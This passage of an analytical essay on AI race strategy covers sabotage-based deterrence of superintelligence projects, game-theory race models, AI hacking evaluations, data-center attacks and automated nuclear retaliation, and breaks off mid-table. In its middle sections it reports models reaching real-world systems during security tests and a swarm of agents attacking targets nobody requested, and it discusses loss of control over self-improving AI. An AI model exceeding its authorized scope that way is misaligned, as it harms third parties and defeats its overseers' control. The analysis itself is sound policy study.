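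The difference in timing matters even more. A leader with secure nuclear forces can wait, but under MAIM the chance to act may disappear once a rival builds superintelligence. A worried state therefore has a reason to attack early, even on weak evidence.

Two countries are also mutually vulnerable only if both have valuable AI projects. China and the United States could each damage the other's projects, but a country with a weak program, such as Russia, has little for the others to sabotage.

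### How much sabotage could deter

A made-up example shows the limits of denial. Suppose a rival has a 0.8 chance of detecting a secret project, and sabotage then has a 0.7 chance of stopping it. The rival stops the project with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the project escapes 44 percent of the time. Other assumptions give different results:

| Chance of detection | Chance that sabotage then works | Chance that the project escapes |
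|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 44% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 28% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 0.7 | 33.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 14.5% |

In the third row, even perfect sabotage leaves a 20 percent chance that a project escapes, because no one can sabotage a project they haven't found. A second, independent attempt at sabotage would cut the chance of escape in the first row from 44 to about 27 percent. But if the other side runs two separate projects under the first row's assumptions, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is 69 percent.

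A 56 percent chance of failure may be too low to deter a project. Suppose the project costs C and success is worth V. Without sabotage, and ignoring any other risk of failure, the project is worth attempting if V is greater than C. With sabotage, 0.44V must be greater than C, so success must be worth at least about 2.3 times the cost. That's a low bar for a technology that might make one country dominant. Adding punishment would deter much more. If the rival also imposed a penalty of ten times the project's cost whenever it stopped the project, success would have to be worth 15 times the cost. This calculation assumes that staying out of the race is harmless, which a government that expects its rivals to go ahead would not accept.

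Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made the related objection that a state would lose about as much by giving up its AI program as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Abecassis agreed that the loss might be too small to stop a determined rival. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the threat would be useful even then, because the rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might avoid a recursion if that was the work most likely to provoke an attack. They also relied on punishment, arguing that other states could justifiably consider more serious measures if the rival ignored every warning.

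### Red lines, secrecy and speed

Several critics said that MAIM lacks clear red lines, the thresholds that would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the recursion itself as the red line. They accept that "AGI" would be too vague, but argue that deterrence can tolerate some ambiguity. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, yet no one has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack.

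A recursion, however, would be harder to notice than a blackout, which is obvious to everyone. It would happen inside a company's computers and might grow gradually out of ordinary AI-assisted research. The difference between a recursion and ordinary research could be as slight as whether employees still read the AI's experimental plans before approving them, which satellites can't detect.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. Jason Ross Arnold warned that states can't observe each other's progress well and that a sudden advance could catch them off guard. Rehman and colleagues feared that poor intelligence would lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these dangers raise the odds of conflict, but attribute them to the race to superintelligence in general rather than to MAIM. Even so, MAIM depends on states being able to find the dangerous projects they threaten to sabotage.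 Hendrycks and Khoja propose transparency. For example, a state might accept inspectors to keep a nervous rival from attacking a harmless data center.

Abecassis also argued that a recursion could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that states could set earlier red lines if necessary. Even months could leave little time to respond. If AI progressed at ten times its normal speed, it would make 30 months of progress at today's pace while a government spent three months confirming a report and consulting its allies. Earlier red lines would give the government more time, but it would have to threaten attacks over work that is not yet dangerous.

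### Hardened targets and the risk of war

States might also make their projects harder to destroy. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centers produce too much heat to be easily built underground, and that a state that fortified them would slow its own research and reveal its intentions. This is persuasive as long as training needs one enormous site. If developers could split the work among many ordinary data centers, they could hide it without building underground. *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that AI development may one day need less centralization and less computing power, and suggests that AI-assisted inspections could help then. Destroying a data center is also less useful after training has finished, because the model's weights can be copied and stored elsewhere.

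The objection that sabotage could lead to war is harder to answer. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja respond that seeking total dominance is coercive, and that sabotage would be self-defense. But the country whose data center is sabotaged may disagree, and its view would determine whether the conflict spreads.

Nuclear weapons complicate the threat further. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that MAIM exists alongside MAD. If China and the United States can still destroy each other, neither can bomb the other's data centers without risking nuclear war, so MAD partly protects the data centers. A state would be most willing to take that risk if it believed its nuclear forces were about to become useless. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that countries such as Russia might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting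 or stealing their rivals' AI.

Cyber sabotage is therefore the most important part of the ladder. If it works, it could stop a project with much less risk of war.

### Whether cyber sabotage is becoming more certain

AI has become much better at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one that was small and weakly defended. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

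On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and that both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools.

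Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95 percent confidence, a success rate of at least about 78 percent on this particular network. It would be a mistake to use that figure as the chance of sabotaging a frontier AI project. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the limits of the test:

- Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching for intruders or responding to them.
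- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials.
- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- The network was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users.

The safeguards and the extra access may not matter much for a state planning sabotage, because a government could use a model without safeguards and an insider could provide a way in. The test's lack of defenders matters more. A company that expected foreign sabotage would have people and AI systems looking for it, and covert sabotage fails if someone notices and repairs the damage. The test also did not show whether a model could stay hidden or cause lasting harm, and an attacker would need to do both to spoil a long training run.

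Tests on real products also show limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 39 percent of hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

Defenders are using AI as well. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). But a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). By late November the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, though none exploited new kinds of weakness (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).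 This suggests that good basic security still helps.

Whether sabotage would succeed depends heavily on who has the better AI. The country behind would have to sabotage the one ahead, which could use its newest model to find and fix flaws first. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were closer to the frontier in cyber skills than in 2025, when they lagged by 6 to 10 months. It cautioned that they might not match the latest jumps in frontier capability. A shorter lag makes sabotage easier for the weaker side, including groups that MAIM's supporters want to keep away from powerful AI.

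Better hacking would raise both probabilities in the example, since the same skills help spies discover a project and saboteurs disrupt it. The chance of success against an ordinary company has probably risen sharply in 2026. There is no public test of the chance against a well-guarded frontier project, so both a government and the rival it wanted to deter would have to guess.

### Attacks on data centers in the Iran war

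Physical attacks on data centers have already happened. The day after the United States and Israel began their 2026 strikes on Iran, Iran sent swarms of drones toward American data centers in the Gulf, according to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). More than six months later, damaged Amazon sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline. Some customers lost their data permanently, as Markovic reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

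In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened American technology companies in the region, including Nvidia and Microsoft. In July it said it had destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. CNBC could not verify the claim (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*).

Iran's attacks support MAIM's assumption that data centers are easy to damage and slow to repair. Iran needed only drones, not hypersonic missiles. But the attacks are weak evidence about deterrence between AI powers, because Iran was already at war and was hitting commercial cloud facilities close to its own territory. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes the aim as countering military might with economic pain, which is closer to punishment than to denying anyone superintelligence. The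 attacks did not keep the United States from resuming its strikes in July. Neither the United Arab Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, whereas an attack on a data center in the United States or China would hit the territory of a nuclear power.

The war may have affected where companies build. MSN reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease at a huge planned data center complex in the Emirates and that the deal appeared to have stalled, but it did not establish that the attacks were the reason. If they were, a company might build somewhere safer and continue its AI project there.

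### Where human control is needed

Unlike a nuclear missile, which stays in its silo until someone launches it, a recursion would keep advancing until someone stopped it. The demand to stop or face sabotage therefore works only on a government that can halt its own project. It must have authority over the companies involved, and people must still be able to shut down the AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that economies could come to depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would be ruinous. A government in that position might be unable to comply even if it were technically able to shut the AI down.

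If people have already lost control of the AI, threatening their government achieves nothing. Sabotage might still stop it, and the government might welcome the help. A joint off-switch would be most valuable in this situation, but it would have to work even if the AI resisted.

People also have to decide whether the evidence justifies an attack. The lower steps of the ladder may leave weeks or months for this, while a missile warning leaves minutes. Leaders can ask for better intelligence or contact the rival, and a mistaken act of covert sabotage would usually do far less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch. MAIM thus leaves more room than MAD for people to take part in strategic decisions. A very fast recursion would remove that room. States might then plant AI agents in each other's data centers, with orders to attack at the first sign of a recursion. A false alarm could set them off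 even if the rival was complying.

The attacker also needs control over the AI that carries out the sabotage. Martin reported that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. A sabotage agent that spread from a data center to the power grid could make a limited operation look like an attack on the whole country. Even an agent that stayed on target could cause the disaster it was sent to prevent if it corrupted the training that keeps a powerful model under control but left the model's abilities intact.

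## A race whose loser cannot retaliate

MAIM gives the country that is behind a way to stop the leader. In Tan's model of the race to AGI, by contrast, the country that comes second cannot sabotage the winner, strike back or appeal to a treaty. Tan concludes that in such a race the prospect of a worldwide catastrophe, however large, would not slow anyone down.

### The leader and the follower

Two states compete to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

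- V, the value of an AGI that works as intended
- S, the follower's share of that value
- π, the chance that the AGI is aligned, meaning that its goals stay compatible with human ones (in the nuclear formula, π was the chance of disarming the opponent)
- D, the damage that each state suffers if the AGI is misaligned
- I, the leader's cost of deployment

The leader can expect

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

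and the follower can expect

SπV − (1 − π)D

Tan assumes that the probability of alignment is π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how quickly that research raises the probability. A state that hurries therefore accepts a lower chance of alignment. If λ is 0.1 a year, it takes about 7 years to reach an even chance and 23 years to reach 90 percent.

The term for ruin, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs. When a state compares leading with following, it subtracts one payoff from the other and the ruin cancels out. Leading is better whenever V is above the preemption threshold:

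V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

A more cautious state would ask whether deployment is worth its risks at all. That requires V to be above the survival threshold:

V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region." In it, a state would rather lead than follow, even though it expects to lose by leading. A small chance of disaster is enough to create this region if the disaster is huge. With S = 0, I = 1, D = 10,000 and a 99 percent chance of alignment, the region still runs from about 1 to 102.

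### A worked example

Suppose the prize is worth 6, the winner takes all of it (S = 0), deploying subtracts 1 from a player's payoff, and the AGI has a 50% chance of being aligned.

| Damage to each state (D) | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 12 | −3 | −5 |
| 100 | 2 | 102 | −48 | −50 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,002 | −498 | −500 |

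Leading is better by 2 in every row. More damage makes both states worse off and widens the suicide region, but it doesn't change which role they prefer. In the first row, a planner who counted both states' losses would wait until the prize was worth 22.

The race gets worse if each state thinks it is the more careful one. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium. It equals D times the difference between the two chances of alignment. Suppose a state gives its own AGI a 50 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's 40 percent. With D at 10, the premium is 1, which covers the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. The people who most fear a catastrophe then have the strongest reason to hurry. Both states can believe they are the safer one, although at least one must be wrong.

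### What waiting is worth

With S = 0, the survival threshold has the same formula as Tan's threshold for a nuclear first strike. In the nuclear case, greater damage discourages an attack because waiting keeps the peace. But in the AGI race, a state that holds back still faces the ruin its rival may cause, so greater damage makes leading and following worse by the same amount.

### Shared ruin is not a threat

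A deterrent threat needs someone who can choose to carry it out or withhold it. Each government has that choice under nuclear MAD, but nobody has it over a disaster caused by a misaligned AGI. The follower can't cause the disaster to punish the leader or call it off to reward restraint. In a policy version of Tan's argument, published by the Lowy Institute, mutually assured destruction is no longer a deterrent but "merely a baseline condition."

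A danger can restrain people without anyone threatening them, as an unstable ledge keeps climbers away, but only if holding back makes them safer. In Tan's model, holding back from the race doesn't make the competitors safer, so the danger doesn't restrain them.

The leader will be deterred only if some of the damage falls on it because it led. In the first row of the table, an expected penalty of 5 on the leader alone would raise the preemption threshold, the point at which the prize justifies the risk, from 2 to 12. Tan suggests imposing such a penalty through private liability. A developer would deposit money with an independent custodian and forfeit it if it deployed an AGI without a safety certificate. Tan's formula calls for a deposit of 2D, twice the damage global ruin would do to one state, and Tan accepts that a deposit this large is impossible. A smaller deposit would still help,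 but no authority can force a great power to make one.

Nuclear retaliation happens because people order it or have built a machine to launch it. The ruin in Tan's model instead happens because people lose control of an AI, so better control reduces the danger without weakening any threat.

### If the loser gets a share

Tan's result can hold even if the winner doesn't take everything. Giving the follower 20 percent of the prize raises the preemption threshold in the example only from 2 to 3.3. The suicide region disappears when the follower's share reaches about 45 percent, or 49.5 percent if D is 100.

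Tan proposes windfall clauses, treaties under which the winner would share its gains, but a winner as dominant as Tan imagines could ignore such a treaty. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead want the United States to become more resilient and better able to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. That would make second place less dangerous without relying on the winner to share.

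The model also leaves out part of the fear of losing. Tan writes that the follower would lose its sovereignty, but when S = 0 and the AGI is aligned, the follower's payoff is zero, the same as for a state at peace in a nuclear standoff. If losing sovereignty lowered the follower's payoff by 10, leading would be better in the example even with no prize.

### If the loser keeps its nuclear weapons

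Nuclear weapons could protect the sovereignty of a state that loses an AI race, since an AI lead is unlikely to let one large power disarm another soon. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. If Fearon is right, states would have less reason to race.

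Deterring the deployment itself would be harder. A government would have to threaten nuclear war because its rival had switched on a computer system, and the rival might not believe the threat. Nuclear weapons therefore reduce the fear of conquest, but the ruin from a misaligned AGI still cancels out.

### If the loser can sabotage the leader

If sabotage has a 56 percent chance of stopping the leader, as in the made-up example for MAIM, the preemption threshold rises from 2 to about 4.5. D still doesn't affect the threshold, but it does affect whether the follower attacks. With D at 10, sabotage cuts the follower's expected loss from 5 to 2.2, so it is worthwhile if it adds no more than 2.8 in other losses, including the risk of war. With D at 100, the limit is 28. A more dangerous AGI thus gives the follower more reason to attack without making the leader more careful.

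*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a single encounter between the United States and China and finds that both would choose sabotage, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. The possibility of preemptive strikes makes the situation less stable. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that better AI surveillance could make covert sabotage infeasible, which would leave states with only missile strikes to threaten each other with.

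### If both states can agree to wait

Tan's follower is always a state whose rival has already deployed, so the model has no payoff for the case in which neither does. If that case is worth zero, like peace in the nuclear standoff, the example changes. With the prize at 6 and D at 10, one state's payoffs are:

| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state waits** | 0 | −5 |
| **This state races** | −3 | −4 |

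The −4 is based on the assumption that if both states race, each is equally likely to deploy first. Each state does best by doing what its rival does, whether that is racing or waiting. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing would be better whatever the rival did.

The same is true throughout the suicide region, because a state that races alone there expects to end up worse off. Mutual restraint could therefore hold in the same region where Tan predicts a race.

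Greater damage now makes restraint easier. With D at 10, the state should wait unless it thinks there is more than a 75 percent chance that its rival is racing. With D at 100, the cutoff is 98 percent. A bigger prize has the opposite effect. If the prize is worth 11 and D is 10, the cutoff falls to about 18 percent.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also find that shared risk can restrain states. In their game, each country develops AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace, and both pay a cost c if either accelerates. The winner gets A, the loser gets B, and a country that keeps to the normal pace against an accelerating rival has a chance x of winning. Mutual restraint is stable if

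c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the shared harm must be above 16. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, instead calculates how likely disaster must be to make a mutual pause stable. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance is enough.

Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before the race starts, and that once it is under way, each state has to assume its rival is accelerating. If so, only the right-hand column of the table above matters, and Tan's conclusion follows. This disagreement can't be settled with algebra because it is about what governments are doing and what they expect each other to do.

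An agreement would also need verification. Tan expects inspections to make the early stages of a race calmer but the end more dangerous. If a state learned that its rival was about to deploy a system, it might deploy its own before finishing it.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from similar stakes and conclude that racing defeats its own purpose. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that the same assumptions imply three dangers.

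A rival that understands the stakes has a reason to attack a state's project before it succeeds. The state could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, the project stayed secret, or the rivals expected to win. But rivals who don't understand the stakes aren't racing, and a project of that size is hard to hide. If the rivals expect to win, the race is close, which leaves no time for safety.

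**Loss of control.** An AI that could defeat every army would be the worst one to lose control of. It would probably have to improve very fast to stay ahead of every competitor, which would leave its developers little time to find ways to control it.

**Concentrated power.** Whoever controlled the AI could also overpower the institutions of their own country, so the United States might lose its democracy even if it won the race.

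Tan's model includes only the loss of control. A loss of democracy would fall on the winner, so it wouldn't cancel out, though an authoritarian government would mind it less.

One of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how easily restraint could fail. In it, the United States believes that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one. The United States considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Verification would have to bring the 20 percent below 10 before waiting became safer.

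Katzke and Futerman think this is achievable because a superintelligence project would need the largest data centers and would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. But such a project could grow out of ordinary commercial research, which is also a problem for MAIM's red line. Katzke and Futerman accept that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make verification harder.

### Whether there is a race to join

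Rendall and colleagues warn of the risks of losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI, but they doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of such a race almost entirely to people and organizations associated with the United States. They also point out that the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which would be strange if it were sure that the loser would lose everything. If they are right, Tan is wrong to take the rival's acceleration for granted, although talk of a race could push China into one.

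Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear power over computer research that looks harmless. Clear signs that AI was rapidly improving itself could change that. A race would also make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

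They recommend sharing safety research even without a treaty. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which help prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Tan's equations support the idea, because a follower is better off if the leader's AGI is more likely to be aligned. If shared research raised that chance from 50 to 80 percent for both states, the suicide region in the example would shrink from 2–12 to 1.25–3.75. The saviour premium would also disappear if each state trusted the other's methods. But a rival with better control over its AI can also use it more effectively against other countries.

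### The laboratory heads who want to slow down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favorably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Tan had used all three as examples of people who justify racing by their belief that they are safer than their rivals.

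These statements are weak evidence of a willingness to wait, because even in a prisoner's dilemma every player wants the others to slow down. Slowing down alone, despite the disadvantage, is better evidence. Anthropic has done a little of this. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. But the law Amodei wants would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race, and the company in front can best withstand a short delay.

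Amodei's more detailed proposals in November met a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). But *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists OpenAI as also wanting to pace development.

Amodei attributed the change of mind to AI's growing ability to build its successors and to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Tan predicts that a "warning shot" of this kind will not slow a race unless it leads to new penalties or a shared prize. The incident seems to have had some effect without either, but the restraint so far amounts to weeks.

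In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold back a model that looks unsafe. In Tan's basic model, by contrast, only time makes AGI safer. If extra care can also make it safer without much delay, a state has less need to choose between safety and keeping its lead.

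Anthropic's delays suggest that at least one developer is less locked into the race than Tan's model implies. But the players in that model are governments, and companies cannot make the agreement between Washington and Beijing that Amodei's plan eventually requires. President Donald Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, still describes the race much as Tan does.

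## Automated nuclear retaliation, from the Soviet Perimeter system to AI

Someone has to order nuclear retaliation, and an attacker may try to kill that person first. In the 1970s Soviet engineers began designing Perimeter, nicknamed Dead Hand, a system that could order retaliation after the country's leaders were dead. Perimeter is the closest thing to a historical test of whether MAD needs humans, although former Soviet officials disagree about how much of the decision to retaliate was automated.

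### How Perimeter worked

On November 13, 1984, US intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles, fired 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, revealed that it had been a rehearsal for Perimeter. Blair, a former US missile launch officer, had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system. They described four steps:

1. The General Staff, the highest military body, sent a coded message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that unlock nuclear missiles, and it allowed the station to act on its own.
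2. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket, which carried a radio transmitter.
3. The rocket took off automatically and relayed the order from space to missiles in Kazakhstan.
4. One of those missiles left its silo and flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, lists three conditions under which the station would send its order in a real war. The equipment must confirm that it has lost contact with the supreme commander, detectors must record nuclear explosions on national territory, and the commander must have authorized this kind of retaliation beforehand. The station would send the order only if all three were met. Neither account mentions checking who carried out the attack.

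Former Soviet officials agree that the command rockets existed but disagree about whether sensors alone could fire them. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in a 1992 interview that light, radioactivity and air pressure would trigger the system and that nobody needed to push a button. The interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a Pentagon-funded study by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995). Nine months later Viktor Surikov, who said he had helped design the trigger, told Hines that the head of the General Staff had rejected it on Korobushin's own advice. A third official, Andrian Danilevich, said the Soviets found automatic systems too dangerous and stopped developing them. But Burr and Savranskaya (2009) note in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that several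 other officials remembered an automatic trigger for use in crises.

Surikov's version seems more likely, since a designer has no obvious reason to deny that his invention went into service. The chapter in *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* supports it. Under the original plan, the rockets would have launched unless someone sent a stop order in time, and planners worried that they might be unable to stop the launch. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* found that the Soviets instead left the decision to a few duty officers deep underground.

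Those officers were in the loop, but they would have known little beyond what the sensors detected. The leader who switched the system on, perhaps hours earlier, made the important decision. Still, an officer could refuse to launch. The United States solved the same problem with people alone. According to Blair, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s the United States authorized some commanders to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

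Perimeter probably still exists. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on "combat duty," according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*.

### A reason to wait

The Soviet Union had little time to check an alarm. Korobushin said its radar could confirm an attack only about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed. According to the journalist Nicholas Thompson, Soviet planners expected 10 to 15 minutes between detection and impact after the United States put Pershing II missiles in West Germany in 1983. A leader who doubted that anyone would survive to retaliate would be under pressure to launch on warning.

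Thompson (2009) argues that Perimeter relieved this pressure. Leaders who received an ambiguous signal could switch the system on and wait. They could switch it off again if the signal came from a flock of geese, but if it came from missiles, retaliation would follow even if the leaders died. One of Thompson's sources, quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, said the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads."

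In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on high clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, waited for further evidence, which never came. A system with Perimeter's conditions would not have fired that night, because its sensors would have found no explosions.

The reassurance works only if leaders trust the system. Perimeter could not protect the missiles that had to receive its order. Surikov said that knowledgeable Soviet leaders did not believe their communications, launch systems and missiles could survive an attack, and so preferred to strike first.

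Once switched on, Perimeter also risked turning a limited nuclear strike into an all-out war. Korobushin said that American exercises in the 1980s included three to five selective nuclear strikes on Soviet territory. If a real strike of that size had also cut communications with Moscow, it might have satisfied Perimeter's conditions while the leaders were still alive and hoping to keep the war small. An officer in the bunker might have suspected this and held back, but the fully automatic version would have launched the entire remaining arsenal.

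### Why a secret system cannot deter

The Soviet Union built Dead Hand and kept it secret, much like the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. Published accounts of Presidential Directive 59, an American strategy document, suggested that the United States might target the Soviet leadership. Korobushin argued that Dead Hand would have made this futile, but American planners who didn't know about the system had no reason to think so.

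Thompson, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), explained that the Soviets kept the system secret because they feared the Americans would disable it if they knew about it, and because they had built it partly to deter themselves. In an interview carried by KPBS (2009), Thompson said that the United States, by contrast, told the Soviets about its airborne command posts in order to deter them.

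While Perimeter was secret, it could therefore calm Soviet leaders but not make American leaders more cautious. It contributed to MAD only insofar as Americans already expected retaliation.

### Throwing away the steering wheel

The argument for telling an enemy that retaliation is automatic is that the enemy might otherwise doubt the threat, since a leader whose country is already in ruins gains little by retaliating. A leader facing such doubt would be safer with no choice about whether to retaliate.

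Schelling used the game of chicken as an illustration. Two drivers race toward each other, and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Schelling's other method was to raise the risk of war gradually, like a mountaineer who edges toward a cliff while tied to a companion, hoping the companion will give in. Unlike the driver without a steering wheel, the mountaineer still has a choice at every step.

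Automating a threat commits a country to carrying it out, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel. The danger depends largely on what triggers the automated response. Two countries can both promise automatic retaliation for a nuclear attack, and nothing happens as long as neither attacks. But a country can also automate a threat to get its way, for example by telling others not to defend a neighbor it has just invaded. If another country has made an equally firm commitment to defend that neighbor, neither can back down, and the threat will be carried out.

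### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving American leaders too little time to respond. They quoted a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, compared with about 30 minutes for a land-based ballistic missile. They proposed an AI-based system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance, and direct the forces.

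The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) described Lowther and McGiffin's proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. The president would still set the response options in advance, but the AI would choose among them. As Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged, this goes further than Perimeter, because the system would choose a response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat. It could also act before any weapon had exploded.

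They offered it as one of four options. The United States could instead build forces better able to survive a first strike, adopt a policy of striking first on intelligence of an imminent attack, or put its own fast weapons near its rivals to push them into arms control. They called none of these attractive and said that, whichever the country chose, their main concern was the shrinking time to respond.

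O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, argued that the time leaders have to respond was not shrinking much. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary ballistic missile, but it is slower over a long flight and so would give leaders more time. Its Poseidon torpedo can threaten a port but cannot reach the headquarters of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces from Nebraska. Submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. O'Brien thought Russia had built the new weapons mainly to get past missile defenses.

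O'Brien is persuasive about most of these weapons, but less so about cruise missiles launched close to Washington, which could still kill a president with little warning. O'Brien preferred to address that danger with mobile command posts, British-style letters of last resort on submarines, or simply restoring the president's aircraft's ability to refuel in mid-air. All three options keep a person in the decision, and refueling would also provide hours more time.

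### An experiment on automated threats

Nobody has publicly used an automated nuclear threat in a crisis, so there is no historical record of how well one works. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested such threats with three survey experiments in Britain. They surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024, and 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024.

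Every participant read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, President Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. In the next, Russia explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO ignored the warning. Some participants read that Putin kept control of the launch, while others read that Russia had announced an AI system would launch automatically when its sensors detected NATO's action. The MPs read both the Putin-controlled and AI-controlled versions, in random order.

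After each version, participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they would support crossing it. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under Putin's control.

| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Estimated chance of nuclear use** | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
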